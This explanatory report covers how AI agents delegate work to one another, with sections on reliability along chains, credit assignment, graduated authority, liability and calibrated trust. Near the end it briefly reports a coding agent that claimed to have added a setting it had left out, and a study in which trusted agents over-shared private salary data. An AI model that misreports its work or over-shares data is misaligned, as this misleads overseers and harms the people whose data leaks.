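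Agents writing mathematical proofs avoid several of the problems that made the smaller coding teams fail. Once the agents have fixed the exact wording of a statement, one agent can use it while another is still trying to prove it. The wording specifies everything the first agent may assume, so the two can't disagree about an unstated rounding rule. The first agent's work can still be wasted if the statement turns out to be false or too hard to prove. But Lean would reject an unfinished proof, so nobody can mistake it for a finished one.

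Early checks also let a team retry failed work. Suppose a project needs 60 parts, and each attempt at a part succeeds 95% of the time, independently of the others. If nobody checks the parts until the end, all 60 are right less than 5% of the time. If a checker catches every failure and the team can attempt each part up to three times, that chance rises to 99%, and the project takes only about 63 attempts on average. The pairs of agents in CooperBench had no chance to retry, because the researchers merged and tested their code only after both agents had stopped.

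A team with a reliable checker has less need for the learned reliability scores described in the previous section, particularly when all its members use the same model. But it still has to estimate whether each agent will finish on time, because an agent that claims a task and then gets stuck delays everyone who needs the result. The team can't use Lean to decide when to reassign the task.

Other large projects have produced results that a computer could test. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions a computer can run. The work took nearly 2,000 sessions and cost $20,000, and the compiler can build the core of the Linux operating system. Google (2026) used teams of agents that criticise and revise one another's work to solve seven open problems in mathematics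 and computer science. The proof checker Lean verified one of the solutions, which had a proof of more than 40 pages. These projects show that agent teams can succeed at ambitious work, but they don't give a success rate to compare with those of the smaller experiments.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes a limit that better checking may not remove. Agents work together efficiently when they can treat one another as tools, with clear requests and clear results, but they have more trouble as long-term colleagues with their own goals and no clear hierarchy. The thousand agents working on Fermat's theorem had one goal and one lead, so their success is weak evidence of how they would manage without either.

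## Proposals for delegation chains among AI agents

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), from Google DeepMind, proposes rules for chains in which agents from different companies could hire one another, and those they hire could hire others in turn. The rules include who checks the work and who is responsible when it fails. For example, a personal assistant might ask a travel-booking agent to book a hotel, and that agent might pass the request to a local specialist. By contrast, the thousand agents that proved Fermat's theorem took their instructions from one lead.

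### How reliability falls along a chain

A simple chain succeeds only if every agent does its part, whether that is the work itself or accurately passing on the request and the result. If five agents each succeed 95% of the time, independently of one another, the chain succeeds 0.95⁵ ≈ 77% of the time.

| Links | Chance that all succeed at 95% each | Reliability each needs for 95% overall |
|---|---|---|
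| 1 | 95% | 95% |
| 5 | 77% | 99.0% |
| 10 | 60% | 99.5% |
| 20 | 36% | 99.7% |

The chain would succeed 95% of the time if the five agents always failed on the same jobs, and 75% of the time if no two ever failed on the same job. Shared weaknesses therefore make a chain more reliable, although they make backup workers less useful. They may also make errors harder to catch, because an agent might not notice a mistake it would have made itself. Tomašev and colleagues warn that if many agents depend on the same few models, one flaw could cause failures across a whole market.

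### Sharing credit and blame

A requester that doesn't know who did the work can't easily learn from the result. In *Sub-delegation and Trust*, Burnett and Oren (2012) give the example of Alice, who asks Bob to book a hotel. Bob asks Charlie, Charlie asks Debbie, and Debbie books a bad one. Burnett and Oren suggest that Alice should lose a little trust in Bob, more in Charlie and most in Debbie.

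Burnett and Oren then simulated agents that could decline a task, do it or pass it on. After each task, an agent updated its trust in everyone further along the chain. They compared six ways of assigning credit or blame, such as splitting it equally or giving it all to the last agent. Contrary to what the hotel example suggests, the group did best when agents nearer the start of the chain received larger shares, or when every agent received the full amount, possibly because Alice deals only with Bob and so mainly needs to know whether his choices turn out well.

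Giving every agent in the chain full credit is easy to abuse. Bob, Charlie and Debbie could pass each task among themselves before handing it to a reliable outsider. If the outsider succeeded ten times, all three would have perfect records without doing any work. Burnett and Oren therefore favour larger shares for earlier agents, because each extra member of the chain then reduces the others' credit.

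Oren (2023), in *Revisiting MAB based approaches to recursive delegation*, shows how a requester can choose the wrong agent if it judges only those it delegates to directly. ("MAB" stands for multi-armed bandit, a standard model of choosing between familiar and untested options.) Suppose A can delegate to B or C. B passes its tasks to D, which succeeds 30% of the time, or to E, which succeeds 90% of the time. C always uses F, which succeeds 60% of the time. If B chooses D and fails while C succeeds, A will prefer C, even though B would be the better choice once it learned to use E.

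Oren's solution is to start with the records of the agents that do the work and calculate back up the chain. If an agent chooses its best subcontractor most of the time but picks one at random on a share ε of tasks, its value is

ε × (average of its subcontractors) + (1 − ε) × (its best subcontractor)

With ε at 0.1, B's value is 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.87, compared with 0.6 for C.

In simulations, taking the whole chain into account consistently improved Thompson sampling, which randomly draws a plausible success rate for each worker based on its record and picks the worker with the highest draw. It made another method worse, probably because that method spent too long trying the many possible chains. When agents had few choices, considering the whole chain made almost no difference.

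Afanador, Baptista and Oren developed an algorithm that uses only an agent's direct experience of others, and found that it improved on several bandit methods. *A coalitional algorithm for recursive delegation* instead guides delegation with formulas that divide a group's gains according to each member's contribution. This method also outperformed the usual bandit approach in tests.

The agents in Oren's simulations could see the whole network. Oren points out that in a real market, a contractor might take credit for successes without saying who did the work, then blame the subcontractor for failures. Suppose a subcontractor does ten tasks and succeeds at eight. With the Beta method described earlier, an accurate record would give the subcontractor an estimate of 0.75. If the contractor reports selectively, the subcontractor's record shows only the two failures, and its estimate is 0.25.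 The contractor's record shows the eight successes, and its estimate is 0.9.

### Public reputation and private trust

Tomašev and colleagues define reputation as a public, verifiable history of an agent's reliability. They define trust in two different ways, as a private threshold that the requester sets for a particular task and as the requester's degree of belief that the agent can do the task as intended. The belief is a reliability estimate, while the threshold is how high that estimate has to be before the requester will rely on the agent.

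The threshold depends on what a failure would cost. Suppose a successful task is worth 10 to the requester. A badly drafted email costs it 1, because somebody can rewrite it, but a mistaken payment costs it 100. For 2, the requester can have somebody check the work and catch any failure before it does harm. If the worker succeeds with probability p, the requester's expected gains are:

- with a check: 10p − 2
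- without a check: 10p − (1 − p) × cost of failure

| Worker's estimated reliability | Drafting an email | Making a payment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | Hire without a check | Do not hire |
| 0.90 | Hire without a check | Hire with a check |
| 0.99 | Hire without a check | Hire without a check |

For the payment, the requester should hire a worker only if its estimated reliability is above 0.2, and skip the check only if that estimate is above 0.98. An agent can therefore be left unsupervised on one task and closely supervised on another, based on the same public record.

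Tomašev and colleagues propose "graduated authority", in which an agent's freedom to act depends on its reputation. Requesters would first use reputation to narrow down the candidates. Less trusted agents would then have spending limits and mandatory oversight, while those with strong reputations would work with little interference. If an agent's reputation suddenly fell, the system would cancel its access and that of the agents it had hired.

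An agent could make its record look better by accepting only easy tasks. Tomašev and colleagues therefore suggest that agents carry separate credentials for particular skills, much as Qiao's method kept a separate record for each kind of task. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) raises the question of how far trust earned on one task should carry over to another. There is rarely enough evidence to delegate anything if too little trust carries over, but agents get tasks they can't do if too much does.

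An agent that delegates a subtask should also pass on only the access the subtask requires. For example, an agent that can edit a company's entire shared drive might let the second agent read a single folder. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) warns that, without explicit rules, delegation can widen access because the second agent may have different tools. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) describes permissions that expire after a set time, that agents can pass on only a fixed number of times, or that require several parties' approval.

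### Who checks the work and who pays

Suppose agent A hires agent B, and B hires agent C. A has no contract with C and may not know that C exists. Under Tomašev and colleagues' proposal, B checks C's work and sends A a signed report along with the result. A then checks B's own work and whether B checked C's work properly.

When agent B signs a report on agent C's work, the signature proves who wrote the report, but not that the report is true. Suppose C's work is right 80% of the time, and B's check catches nine out of ten mistakes without rejecting any good work. The work that B approves is then right about 98% of the time. If B signs everything without looking, the approved work is right only 80% of the time, and the signatures look the same. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that an independent body certify B's checking process.

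They also recommend dividing a task until somebody can verify each part, for example with a software test or a mathematical proof. This makes failures easier to locate, but dividing the task can also cause new ones, as it did when the invoice program's rounding rule was split between two agents.

If A contracts with B and B subcontracts to C, each is responsible to the party that hired it. If C's mistake harms A, B must compensate A even though C was at fault, and B can then claim from C. A person at the head of a long chain could hardly investigate every agent in it, so Tomašev and colleagues propose "liability firebreaks", points where an agent must either accept full responsibility for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the person for new authority.

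Accepting responsibility amounts to selling insurance. If a failure costs 100, an agent that guarantees the earlier five-link chain will pay out an average of 22.6 per job. If it mistakenly believes that each link is 99% reliable, it will expect to pay only 4.9 and may charge far too little. In that case, the guarantee protects the requester only until the agent runs out of money.

Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose that workers put down a deposit, which they could lose if they fail. This is like the fine in payment on results, except that the worker pays in advance and so can't avoid it by going bankrupt. However, a reliable worker that can't afford the deposit won't get the job.

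Tomašev and colleagues warn that people who receive too many approval requests from agents may start approving them without reading them. They want agents to interrupt people more often when a task is risky or uncertain, and less often when it is routine. They explicitly recommend calling on people as needed in uncertain situations, although *Safe Bilevel Delegation (SBD)* (2026) criticises their proposal for relying on human checkpoints at fixed intervals.

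### What has been tested

Tomašev and colleagues report no experiments. Other researchers have tested ideas similar to parts of the proposal, though mostly in simulations or small teams. For example, in *Trust decision-making in multi-agent systems*, Burnett, Norman and Sycara simulated agents that could use incentives, monitoring and reputation to make delegation possible when trust was low.

| Part of the proposal | Evidence |
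|---|---|
| Separate records for different kinds of task | Qiao's experiments with teams of two and three language-model agents |
| Oversight that depends on trust | Simulations by Burnett and colleagues |
| Tracing results through a chain | Simulations by Burnett and Oren and by Oren |
| Checking work against a recorded agreement | Xue and colleagues' experiments with teams of three coding agents |
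| Signed reports passed up a chain, liability firebreaks and deposits | Proposed without a test by Tomašev and colleagues |

None of these experiments tested the whole system with language-model agents that had their own interests and could hire one another freely. The simulations of chains used simple agents with fixed abilities, while Qiao's and Xue's agents shared a goal.

Widely used protocols also lack some of the features that the proposal needs. Tomašev and colleagues examined four that agents use to work with tools and with one another. The Model Context Protocol, which connects models to tools and data, has no built-in way to give an agent partial use of a tool, such as permission to read but not edit. Under the A2A protocol, through which agents exchange tasks, a requester accepts a task as complete when the worker marks it complete. Tomašev and colleagues suggest adding a field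 that specifies the required evidence before work begins, so that a worker unable to provide it would have to decline the task.

The extra checks take time and money. Tomašev and colleagues accept that small, routine tasks should skip most of them. They also worry that only wealthy users will be able to afford reliable delegation, and call for a minimum level of protection for everyone.

### Promises that others can believe

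Two agents with accurate reliability estimates may still fail to make a deal, because a worker that delivers first risks not being paid and a requester that pays first risks getting nothing. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe et al., 2020) calls such cases commitment problems. Its research agenda for helping AI systems and people cooperate treats better information and believable promises as separate goals.

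A promise to pay if and only if the work arrives would solve this problem, provided the worker could believe it. Dafoe and colleagues list several ways to make promises believable, including contracts, trusted third parties and secure hardware. The deposits and held payments in *Intelligent AI Delegation* are examples of these methods. But someone still has to judge whether the work is good enough, and the film company in the earlier examples had a reason to judge unfairly.

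Reputation can also make a promise believable because it serves as collateral, as Dafoe and colleagues explain. Suppose an agent could gain 30 by taking a payment and doing nothing, and its reputation earns it an extra 5 on each future job. It will be honest only if it would lose more than six such jobs by cheating. An agent has little to lose if it is about to leave the market or can return under a new name.

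*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) suggests giving each agent a unique identifier so that its reputation follows it. This may not be enough, because an agent's owner could claim to be running one system while running another. The agent's record would then describe a different system from the one doing the work. The paper therefore calls for monitoring that can confirm which system is running without exposing private data.

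Hammond and colleagues also discuss a form of trust that doesn't depend on past behaviour. AI agents consist of code, so one agent could in theory read another's code or run a copy of it to see what it would do. They note that this can in theory reduce the harm caused by mistrust, but that researchers have yet to study it among real agents with competing interests.

A binding promise can stop a worker from cheating, but it can't make an incompetent one succeed. Agents that can make believable promises can also make more believable threats. Hammond and colleagues note that ransomware is more profitable if victims are sure that paying will restore their data. A commitment that nobody can cancel is dangerous if it rests on a mistake. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built the Perimeter system to guarantee a nuclear response even if its leaders were incapacitated. Once triggered, it would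 have left little chance to stop the launch. Dafoe and colleagues add that better cooperation can harm outsiders, as when bidders agree to fix prices or criminals use reputation systems to find reliable partners.

### When more trust does harm

Trust is useful when it matches a worker's actual reliability. In the payment example, suppose the requester believes that a worker is 99% reliable when the true figure is 80%. The requester skips the check and loses 12 on average instead of gaining 6, so the mistake costs it 18. The opposite mistake costs only 1, because a requester that believes a 99% reliable worker is 80% reliable pays for an unnecessary check and gains 7.9 instead of 8.9.

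Hammond and colleagues describe a case from the 2003 Iraq war in which an automated American missile defence system shot down a British plane and killed both people on board. The operators had a minute to override the system but relied on its output.

Too much trust can also lead agents to share information they should keep private. *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) studied pairs of language-model agents in which one held sensitive information and the other asked for help with a task. For example, if a project manager needs the total cost of a team's salaries to plan a budget, the agent holding the records might also reveal each person's name and pay. The researchers varied how much the first agent trusted the second, and higher trust generally led to more over-sharing.

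They also report that higher trust made the agents more successful at their tasks, and call this combination of greater success and more over-sharing the "trust-vulnerability paradox". The evidence for greater success is weak, because the success rates they quote for one model are identical to its rates of over-sharing. The experiment's design also created part of the link between trust and over-sharing, since a higher trust setting relaxed the checks on what the agent could disclose. The experiment therefore shows what can happen when trust controls access to information, but not that trust has to control it.

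Xu and colleagues tested two defences. One divided the sensitive information among several agents so that none could reveal all of it, and the other added an agent to supervise disclosures. Both reduced over-sharing when trust was high.

*Trust-Gated Capability Control* (2026) adds that a single trust score can miss an agent that cooperates fully but is wrong. The coding agent described earlier, which reported adding a setting it had left out, may have been one. A requester should therefore judge a worker's willingness and accuracy separately, and base the worker's access on the task. For example, even a reliable budget planner has no use for individual salaries if it needs only the total.
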